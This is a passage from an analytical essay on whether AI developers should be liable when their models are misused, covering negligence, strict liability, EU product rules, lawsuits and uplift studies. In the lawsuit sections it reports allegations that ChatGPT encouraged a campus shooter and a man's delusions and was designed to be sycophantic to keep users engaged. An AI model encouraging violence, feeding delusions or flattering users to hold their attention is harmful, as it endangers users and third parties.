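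This makes the Betamax a poor precedent for hosted models, at least morally. Cox is a better comparison because it kept dealing with its customers, but it could only warn infringers or disconnect them. Disconnecting a household because a teenager had pirated some songs would also have stopped his mother from working. A model provider can refuse one request and answer the next, so its precautions burden honest users much less. If a supplier is excused because it could not stop wrongful uses without also stopping lawful ones, the excuse should weaken as the supplier gets better at telling them apart.

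How much a provider's share of blame shrinks depends on what the provider can see. Bogen and colleagues stress that filters are imperfect and that an innocuous answer can do harm in the wrong hands. A user who already has a recipe for a toxin may need only one ordinary fact about a chemical reaction. The letters in Case A are also innocuous in themselves but open to misuse, and refusing to write any of them would be unfair to banks. But a request to rewrite a letter so that elderly people will not suspect fraud reveals the user's intent. Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than expect perfect results.

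A developer that releases open weights is much more like Sony after it sold a Betamax than one that hosts its model is, because whoever runs a published model decides whether to filter its outputs. But the developer usually could have offered hosted access instead, while Sony could not have kept every Betamax on its own premises.

Providers sometimes reply that their terms forbid misuse, so anyone who gets around the safeguards is acting improperly. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), which Grimmelmann wrote with A. Feder Cooper, responds to an AI company that said this about users who manipulate a model into reproducing its training text. The article compares the company's surprise to that of the policeman in *Casablanca* who is shocked to find gambling in a casino he knows well. It also notes that pirate websites carry notices telling visitors not to infringe. Engineers who build secure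 systems expect attacks, and a credit-card processor that loses its customers' details to a hacker cannot excuse itself by saying that the hacker misbehaved. The article leaves open whether providers of generative AI should have a similar obligation. The comparison is inexact because a card processor guards information that people entrusted to it, while a fraud victim may have had no dealings with the model's provider. It still shows that forbidding misuse in the terms of use is not in itself a precaution.

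### What a court leaves undecided

A supplier who wins in court may still deserve blame. If Cox really did keep repeat infringers for their subscriptions while disconnecting people who fell behind on their bills, one can think badly of it without thinking it owed anyone a billion dollars. The justices ruled that Cox's conduct did not meet their test for contributory infringement, but they did not say that Cox had behaved well. Justice Thomas's explanation concerned the proper role of judges: they were reluctant to extend a kind of liability that Congress had not written into the statute.

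Other defendants won for reasons that had even less to do with their behaviour. Congress had protected the gunmakers by statute, and Mexico's suit against them failed because of what its complaint alleged, before anyone had heard evidence about what they knew. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx. In a criminal trial the prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a company that probably intended to help criminals can be acquitted. Most people would want a high standard of proof before sending someone to prison, but they do not apply it when deciding whether to trust or work for a company.

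Someone who does not deserve blame can also be liable, as the company that employed the careless cleaner might be. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, the owner of a concert hall may have to pay when a band plays songs without permission, even if he did not know about it.

The law can also change while the conduct stays the same. The Supreme Court reversed an appeals court's ruling that Cox's treatment of its customers was contributory infringement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could amend the Copyright Act if it disagrees with the Supreme Court, for instance by defining what it means to contribute materially to an infringement or how much a provider must know. A provider that then did what Cox did might be liable, even if its motives were no worse than Cox's.

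## Negligence law and the first lawsuits over crimes aided by chatbots

Twitter, Cox and the gunmakers won largely because nobody could show that they had meant to help a wrongdoer. Someone who sues for negligence does not have to prove intent, but must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure hurt them. A motorist who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable even if he meant no harm, and a developer might be liable to a crime victim on the same basis. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

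### What the victim has to prove

The victim must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. American judges start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care to the people at risk, but make exceptions for particular kinds of case. She must then prove breach, meaning that the defendant did less than a reasonably careful person would. In 1947 Learned Hand, the appeals judge in the Falcone case, gave a rough formula under which a person is careless if he fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a thief has a one in ten chance of getting in through an unlocked door and taking goods worth $20,000, the owner should be willing to spend up to $2,000 on a lock.

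To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Showing that the defendant's product played a part is not enough. If a developer skipped a safety test that would have found nothing, skipping it did not cause the crime. The harm must also be of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen.

Defendants often reply that the criminal, not they, caused the harm. Ramakrishnan cites a principle from the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law: if the defendant's conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime does not excuse him. The cleaner who propped open the side door was careless because a burglar might walk in, so the burglary does not excuse her. In 2008 Florida's highest court recognised that anyone who keeps anthrax has a similar duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

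But judges have also ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, even though some unlicensed buyer will eventually hit somebody. Selling cars is an ordinary trade, and judges do not want juries to second-guess it whenever a customer drives badly. A general-purpose model is much like a car when it drafts letters, and perhaps more like anthrax if it can help a beginner make a biological weapon. A developer might therefore owe a duty to victims of the second use but not the first.

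Courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The pensioners in Case A lost money and the people pictured in Case B suffered distress, so they might well lose a negligence suit even if they could prove that the developer had been very careless.

Ramakrishnan proposes that judges fill this gap by borrowing from criminal law and the law on deliberate torts such as fraud. A developer would then have to take care not to release an AI agent that does things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. That would help a customer cheated by a malfunctioning AI sales agent. It would probably not help the pensioners, because the chatbot in Case A did only what an innocent secretary might have done, and the fraudster did the cheating.

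### Paying for all misuse, or for none

Under strict liability, a developer pays if its model contributed to a victim's loss, however careful the developer was. Many legal scholars favour some form of this rule for AI, but Ramakrishnan thinks applying it to all misuse would produce results that virtually no court would accept. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. In another example, a model makes sending emails much more efficient, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to more computers. The developer has helped both people, but only in the way a good programming teacher or a maker of office software might have.

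Ramakrishnan also imagines a university that gets a model's weights from the developer and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He would let the patient sue the university but not the developer, unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. The example shows how far back along the supply chain strict liability could reach, though it isn't misuse in the usual sense, since nobody set out to wrong the patient. Because so many uses of a general-purpose model are hard to foresee, the developer would also struggle to insure against the results. Judges have refused for a similar reason to make the manufacturers of sound components pay for defective machines that other companies built from them.

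At the other extreme, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in 2024 that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs", and not to the base models underneath. Ramakrishnan says it is indefensible, in law and in principle, to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse of their models, though he does not say exactly how much they should be liable for.

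Ng's rule gives the right answer about the university, which built a specific application badly. The rule would mainly protect developers who publish their weights, and would do less for a company like OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT as well as the model inside it. In Case B no company built an application, so the victims could sue only the strangers who retrained the model and the people who made the pictures, even if the developer could easily have predicted the retraining. Ng's rule would also excuse a developer that stored a dangerous model so carelessly that someone stole it.

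In Ramakrishnan's view, strict liability has a more general problem. A developer would have to pay for all the harm its model does but could not charge for all the good. Suppose that answering questions about a certain kind of computer code is worth $10 million a year to the public. The developer collects $1 million of this in fees, and a few users use the answers to do $2 million in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses $1 million a year by answering, so it trains the model to refuse, and the public loses a service worth far more than the damage. Under negligence, the developer can keep answering as long as it has taken every precaution worth taking.

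An English judge gave the classic reply to this objection in 1880, when he said that if the owner of a dangerous machine cannot pay for the damage it causes out of its earnings, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan answers that strict liability would affect not only whether a model exists but also thousands of smaller choices, distorting what the model will discuss and whom the company will serve. He adds that fear of lawsuits has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

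Under negligence, the victims still bear the $2 million. Ramakrishnan says he is mostly concerned with preventing harm and preserving benefits, not with what is fair between developer and victim. One could accept his whole argument about incentives and still think a company that profits from a risky service should compensate the people it hurts, even if the company does not deserve blame.

### Weil's case for strict liability

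The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law will miss some of the most important decisions developers make. A lorry driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk than if he had taken the short one, but no court will call him negligent if he drives carefully. Strict liability would make him consider whether the view was worth the risk. Weil thinks developers are in a similar position. A court can ask whether a company omitted a reasonable precaution, but if a danger comes from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, no such precaution exists, and the real mistake may have been releasing the model at all.

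Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find people negligent for doing something they cannot do safely. American judges have said so about drugs too harmful for anyone to take, and a British judge said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. A developer that told a jury it had no idea how to control its model would probably hurt its own case.

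This argument is persuasive about malfunctions, such as a model that steals on its own initiative, which are Ramakrishnan's main examples. It is less persuasive about misuse, because judges have often shielded the decision to sell from liability when the danger comes from customers, as they did for car dealers. A fraud victim who argued that a company should never have released a useful chatbot would probably find judges less receptive than would someone whom the chatbot itself had robbed.

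Weil also points out that it will be hard to prove that a particular failure of care caused a particular injury. If a developer skipped a month of testing, the victim must show that the testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have acted on it. Ramakrishnan thinks judges will relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear, as they have before. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard, because nobody had seen the man for more than five hours. The shipowner had to pay even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

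Because developers can't charge for some of AI's benefits, Weil suggests that the government subsidise useful AI while leaving strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a company treats any particular request. A company with a large grant would still lose money by answering the questions about code, so it would still refuse them. The government would have to pay it to answer specific kinds of question, which would take more expertise than legislators are likely to have.

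A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, as courts already do for activities like blasting with dynamite. This would spare the programming teacher and still cover a model that can design new pathogens. But the line would be hard to draw. If the ability to attack a power grid is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software is too, and defenders need to find those flaws to repair them. Courts have also usually applied the existing rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

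Even for catastrophes, strict liability has a weakness, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion in harm. The first three columns of figures below follow from his example. The last adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected loss, which is at most $5 billion times the probability of the catastrophe.

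| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer will choose it, because it would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But if a jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer still does better by choosing the basic one and risking liability. Negligence therefore gives the developer a better incentive than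 strict liability in this example, but the incentive may still be too weak. Ramakrishnan concedes that no form of liability can adequately deter harms that would bankrupt the company.

### The incentive not to look

If a developer tests its model and finds that it would be useful to hackers, a victim's lawyer can show the results to a jury. The results may help prove that the model contributed to an attack. They may also prove that the company knew of the danger, and a company that knowingly ran a serious risk may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Testing can also help the developer, because careful testing is evidence of reasonable care, but lawyers have seen manufacturers of toxic chemicals decide that it was safer not to investigate the risks. Ramakrishnan worries more that AI companies will do the same, because they employ most of the people who understand the risks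 and no strong regulator makes them investigate.

If strict liability replaced negligence, an AI company would still prefer not to produce proof that its model had caused harm, and evidence that it knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages.

The need to prove causation may also affect how developers release their models. A victim may never find out which model a hacker ran on his own machine, so a developer that publishes a model's weights is harder to sue than a provider that hosts the model and may have records of the attack. Yet Ramakrishnan considers publishing the weights the riskier way to release a model. Under negligence law, a jury may still think the developer had no good reason to publish them.

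These are predictions about what a selfish company would do, and some evidence points against them. In June 2026 OpenAI itself reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company interested only in its legal position would hardly have volunteered that. But a company can stop a voluntary practice, and outsiders cannot easily tell which tests it decided not to run.

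Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could counter the incentive by making a developer that loses a suit pay extra if it had not looked for such harms or had not hired independent investigators. In the worst cases, its directors might have to pay personally. He doubts this would be enough, and thinks independent inspectors should check companies' work before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

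### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. The widow of one of those killed has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor brought a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026) in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

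OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Whether the company could have known depends on what it had to foresee. It presumably did not know that this man would attack this campus on that day, but the cleaner did not know which burglar would come through the door either. Any company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that a few of them will ask for help with violence. But if that were enough for liability, every shop that sells kitchen knives could be liable for stabbings. The suit will probably be stronger if the man's messages clearly showed what he intended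 and a reasonable monitoring system would have noticed.

The argument about warning has considerable legal support. Americans generally have no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The best-known exception is a 1976 ruling by California's highest court that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot provider may receive as much of a person's thoughts as a therapist hears, but nobody at the company has agreed to treat him, and perhaps only software reads his messages. This defence answers only part of the accusation, because the woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, not just that the company stood by while the shooter planned it.

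The two sides also disagree about free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's argument that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, does not protect the company from the suit. Law360's reports give the parties' arguments but no ruling.

The nearest thing to a precedent is a 2025 ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which another federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims, including negligence, over a chatbot's alleged part in her son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and declined to hold at that stage that its words were protected speech. The ruling shows that a developer can owe a duty to its own users, at least on the facts the mother alleged, but it does not establish what a developer owes to a stranger whom a user shoots. The parties agreed to settle in January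 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

Ramakrishnan discusses another killing, in which a man with delusions killed his mother because he believed she was conspiring against him. A bank acting for the mother's estate sued OpenAI in California in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. The bank also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model a day before Google's. If true, this would be strong evidence of breach. In response to a different suit about the same model, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

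This killing is closer to a malfunction than to misuse, because the man apparently did not seek ChatGPT's help with a crime he had already chosen. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from such a malfunction alone that the company was careless. That inference seems reasonable when a chatbot tells a man that his mother is plotting to murder him. It would be much weaker if a chatbot had told a gunman when a building was busiest, since it might properly tell a caterer the same thing.

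### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges in its 83-page complaint that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The case went to a federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

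Uthmeier has also proposed a law under which companies whose chatbots take part in crimes would face heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The law's reach would depend largely on what counts as taking part. If a company had to pay whenever its chatbot gave a criminal useful information, the law would amount to strict liability for misuse, and the developer in Ramakrishnan's example would have to pay for the beginner's theft.

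On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking to it. They also say ChatGPT has sometimes encouraged users to harm others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds the allegation that it has helped users plan mass shootings, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also mentions hacking.

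OpenAI replied in a statement to reporters that no system can be perfect, that it has built better protections for young people than many competitors, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The statement was not a legal defence, and none of the allegations has yet been through a trial.

These suits rest on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading their customers. A state can win such a case by showing that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe while it knew of serious risks. It may not have to prove that the company owed a duty to a shooting victim, or that the gunman would have failed without the chatbot. That probably makes the suits easier to win than the private ones, but we would also learn less from a victory about who is to blame for the shootings, because whether a company was honest about its product is a separate question from whether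 the product was dangerous.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI shares human values. That demand has little to do with misuse by customers and suggests that some attorneys general are using the courts to seek the kind of regulation that Ramakrishnan would prefer to come from legislators.

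### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union has chosen a limited form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, whereas US courts have not settled the question. Under the directive, an injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but will have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

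That requirement keeps the directive well short of making developers pay for all misuse. A model that taught a thief to program would not be defective, since it should teach people to program. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Under the directive's preamble, reasonably expected use includes some misuse, but the examples given are an inattentive machine operator and the behaviour of children. A victim of deliberate crime would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to resist misuse by criminals. If she succeeded, the manufacturer could not owe her less because a criminal had also contributed to the harm.

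The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the pensioners in Case A would probably recover nothing under it, much as they might lose a negligence suit in America. The companies whose computers the customer attacked in Case C could not use it either, because only individuals can claim. Both groups could still sue under national negligence laws. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

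The European rules also give companies less reason to avoid looking for risks. A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available to anyone at the time was not enough to reveal the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. A company therefore gains nothing under this defence by skipping a test that its competitors run. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that its product was defective if the company refuses.

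Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. The exemption is meant to protect volunteers and researchers, much as Jeremy Howard wanted to protect small developers. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects. American product liability would probably have a similar gap, since Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly does not cover a developer that publishes a model without any commercial motive. That developer could still be liable for negligence, unless a judge made an exception.

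The outcome is less clear for a large company that gives its weights away. It may hope the free model will attract customers to its other products, and a court could well regard that as commercial. If the company withholds its training data and code, a court might also doubt that the model is open-source software. The people in Case B would then have a manufacturer to sue. They would still have to show that they suffered medically recognised harm, and that an image model is defective if strangers can retrain it to make sexual pictures of real people.

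## How much a model adds to a wrongdoer's ability, by experiment

Slater wanted to know whether his shop clerk's customer could easily buy the same goods elsewhere. A fraud victim who sues for negligence has to show that she would have kept her money if the developer had been careful. Both issues concern how necessary the help was. That is partly a question of fact, and researchers can answer some of it by giving a model to some people but not to others and comparing how well they do.

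### How an uplift study works

Uplift is the measured gain in a person's ability to do a harmful task when they have access to a model. Suppose researchers want to measure how much uplift a chatbot gives people who write fraudulent letters posing as banks. They can't ask volunteers to defraud anyone, so they choose a harmless substitute, such as writing a letter that gets other volunteers, who have agreed to receive such letters, to click on a link. They recruit 200 people with about the same experience and toss a coin to decide whether each one gets the chatbot. If people chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might all choose the chatbot, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the motivation had helped.

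Both groups keep the ordinary internet, because a real swindler would have it too. The scorers should not know which group wrote each letter. The researchers should announce beforehand what will count as success, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. The stand-in task has to be about as hard as the participants can manage, because if almost everybody or almost nobody succeeds, the two groups will look alike even if the chatbot helps a good deal.

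*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label doesn't specify how researchers designed a study, what quantity they estimated, or even whether AI made people better or worse at the task. A report of "no uplift" can therefore mean several things, including that the study was too small to detect any.

### A trial in a real laboratory

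*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that companies normally add to catch dangerous requests, so the trial tested something closer to an unprotected model than to the product ordinary customers get.

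The main measure of success was finishing all three central tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no models (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be luck. The data are reasonably compatible with a success rate for the model group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times it (95% confidence interval).

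Some of the other results favoured the models. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the tasks, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

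The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the central tasks.

Forecasts of the trial's results were far off. Before the results came in, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them. Lepora and Goodin judge by what could have been expected beforehand. By that standard, a developer that released an unprotected model in early 2025 with the same expectations as these forecasters would deserve no credit for the model proving less useful to beginners than expected.

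One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing something. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give another explanation. They analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice.

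Bad advice from the models held back participants in the trial, as did their own poor manual skills. Better models would hardly help with manual skills, but they can give better advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The trial is therefore a poor guide to newer models, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning in June 2026 about what novices could do with one of its models.

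Other researchers test people at a computer, which is quicker and safer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one such study, in which ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did longer computer tasks. Such a study can show whether a model helps someone answer a question about viruses, but the laboratory trial suggests that the same person may still fail at the laboratory work.

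### When the model does the work itself

Hacking requires no lab work, so good advice brings a person closer to a finished attack in cybersecurity than in biology. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one cybersecurity beginner who used an AI hacking agent in a national "capture the flag" contest, where competitors break into practice systems. The study compares the beginner's results with those of competitors who had no agent, and suggests that AI may let newcomers think about strategy sooner. But the beginner was already a skilled IT professional, and with only one participant we can't separate the agent's contribution from the person's talent.

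Researchers can also test a model without a human user. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes models working alone inside simulated company networks. One of these networks requires a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model can complete an attack like this without help, a complete beginner who can start the program has gained most of an expert's ability, and no control group is needed to show it. The tests can't show how the model would fare against a real company, because the simulated networks have no defenders fighting back.

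### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask about the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights openly, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. They complain that worries about biological weapons rested on models' ability to supply facts that were already on the internet. Two early studies had found that models gave people no significant advantage over an internet search in finding such facts, though those models are now long out of date.

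Their framework has six steps, and they apply it to two misuses, one of which is the subject of Case B, sexual pictures of real people. The first step is to identify who would do what, and with what resources. In this case, the wrongdoers are mostly individuals or online groups who make pictures of people they know or of celebrities. The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and one automated service on Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

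The third step covers existing defences, such as a nonprofit that gets websites to take down known pictures. The fourth looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues found plenty, since someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and then release that version for people with no skill to use. The fifth step asks how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them, though websites can stop distributing versions made specially for this purpose. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and good defences were hard to find.

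They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Attackers already had other automated tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. This conclusion assumed, as they acknowledged, that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

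That assumption now looks doubtful. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on the people repairing the damage may be a sign that the system is working. A finding of low marginal risk can be right at the time and wrong two years later, so developers who rely on one should check when it was made.

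Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete analysis may still have the right conclusion. They acknowledged that their own framework doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet and offers no way to weigh the added risk against the good a release would do.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a million people use a model, and one in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, has a criminal aim. Each tries once. Without the model 10% would succeed, and with it 12% do, so the model raises the number of successful crimes from ten to twelve.

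A journalist could truthfully write that twelve criminals used the model, and the developer could truthfully answer that ten of them would have succeeded anyway. If the model never causes anyone to fail, two of the twelve victims would certainly have escaped without it. But each victim has only a one in six chance of being one of those two, so none of them could prove that the model probably made the difference in her case.

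An effect of this size is also very hard to detect. By the usual formula, a trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 12% from 10%, and the laboratory trial had fewer than 80 in each. If we apply the range from its pooled analysis to the example, only to illustrate its width, the model might do anything from preventing about three crimes to adding sixteen.

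Suppose a rival model gives exactly the same help. If all 100 criminals would switch to the rival, there would be twelve crimes whether or not the first developer released its model, so the release adds none. If only half would switch, there would be eleven crimes without the release, so it adds one. The same calculation applies to the rival. But if neither developer released its model, there would be ten crimes, so the two releases together add two even when neither adds any alone. The three tear-gas firms were in this position, and the experiment can't settle what each of them should be held responsible for.

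How much two extra crimes matter depends on how serious they are. The benefit of a million people's honest use of a chatbot may well outweigh the harm from two small frauds, but it would hardly outweigh the harm from two epidemics.

### How long criminals can't get it elsewhere

Until a rival catches up, the first developer to release a model with some ability can't excuse itself by saying that criminals could have used another model. After that, the excuse is stronger if the rival's weights are open, because a rival that hosts its model may still refuse to help a criminal.

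Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated the delay for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

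The delay seems shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's weights had already been public for 29 days by then, so someone who wanted that level of ability on his own machine had to wait only 64 days after a closed model first offered it. This is the figure that matters for the excuse. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but a criminal has no particular reason to prefer an American model.

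A model's general test scores can be a poor guide to its dangerous skills. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. If that worked, Kimi gave the public a good general assistant that was not equally good at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see beforehand. Open models may therefore be further behind than their public scores suggest.

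There is no settled trend either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag that grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the lag shrank from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. The evidence for biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was also only a few months behind on biological tasks.

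So the excuse that "they could get it elsewhere" is usually false for between two months and most of a year after a first release. In the invented example, if the two extra crimes happen every month, a developer six months ahead of everyone else adds twelve crimes before the excuse becomes true. Defenders can also use those six months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models reached everyone.

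Fasano and colleagues estimate the head start at about five months. Their post comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making its own caution look good. They also treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, though it scores five points lower on Epoch's index. If the index is right, the head start had not quite ended by October.

A developer that matches an existing model's abilities and publishes its weights has a better excuse than the first developer to reach them, but not a complete one, because criminals could previously get those abilities only from companies that could monitor them and refuse. How much publishing the weights adds to what criminals can do depends on how well those companies' safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe just because it is closed.

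### The shifting baseline

Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines for marginal risk, including older technology, closed models, and a hypothetical alternative release. Allowing several is reasonable, since people want to know different things. But it also lets a developer choose the comparison that makes its release look harmless, which is usually a comparison with the best model available shortly before.

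Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises criminals' success rate by two percentage points over the model before. The first raises it from 10% to 12%, and the tenth from 28% to 30%. Each developer can show that its own release added only two crimes for every hundred criminals, but together the releases tripled the number of crimes. The harm adds up in much the same way in Glover's example, where each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl and together they take the whole meal. Here, though, each developer also measures its effect against a baseline that earlier releases have already raised.

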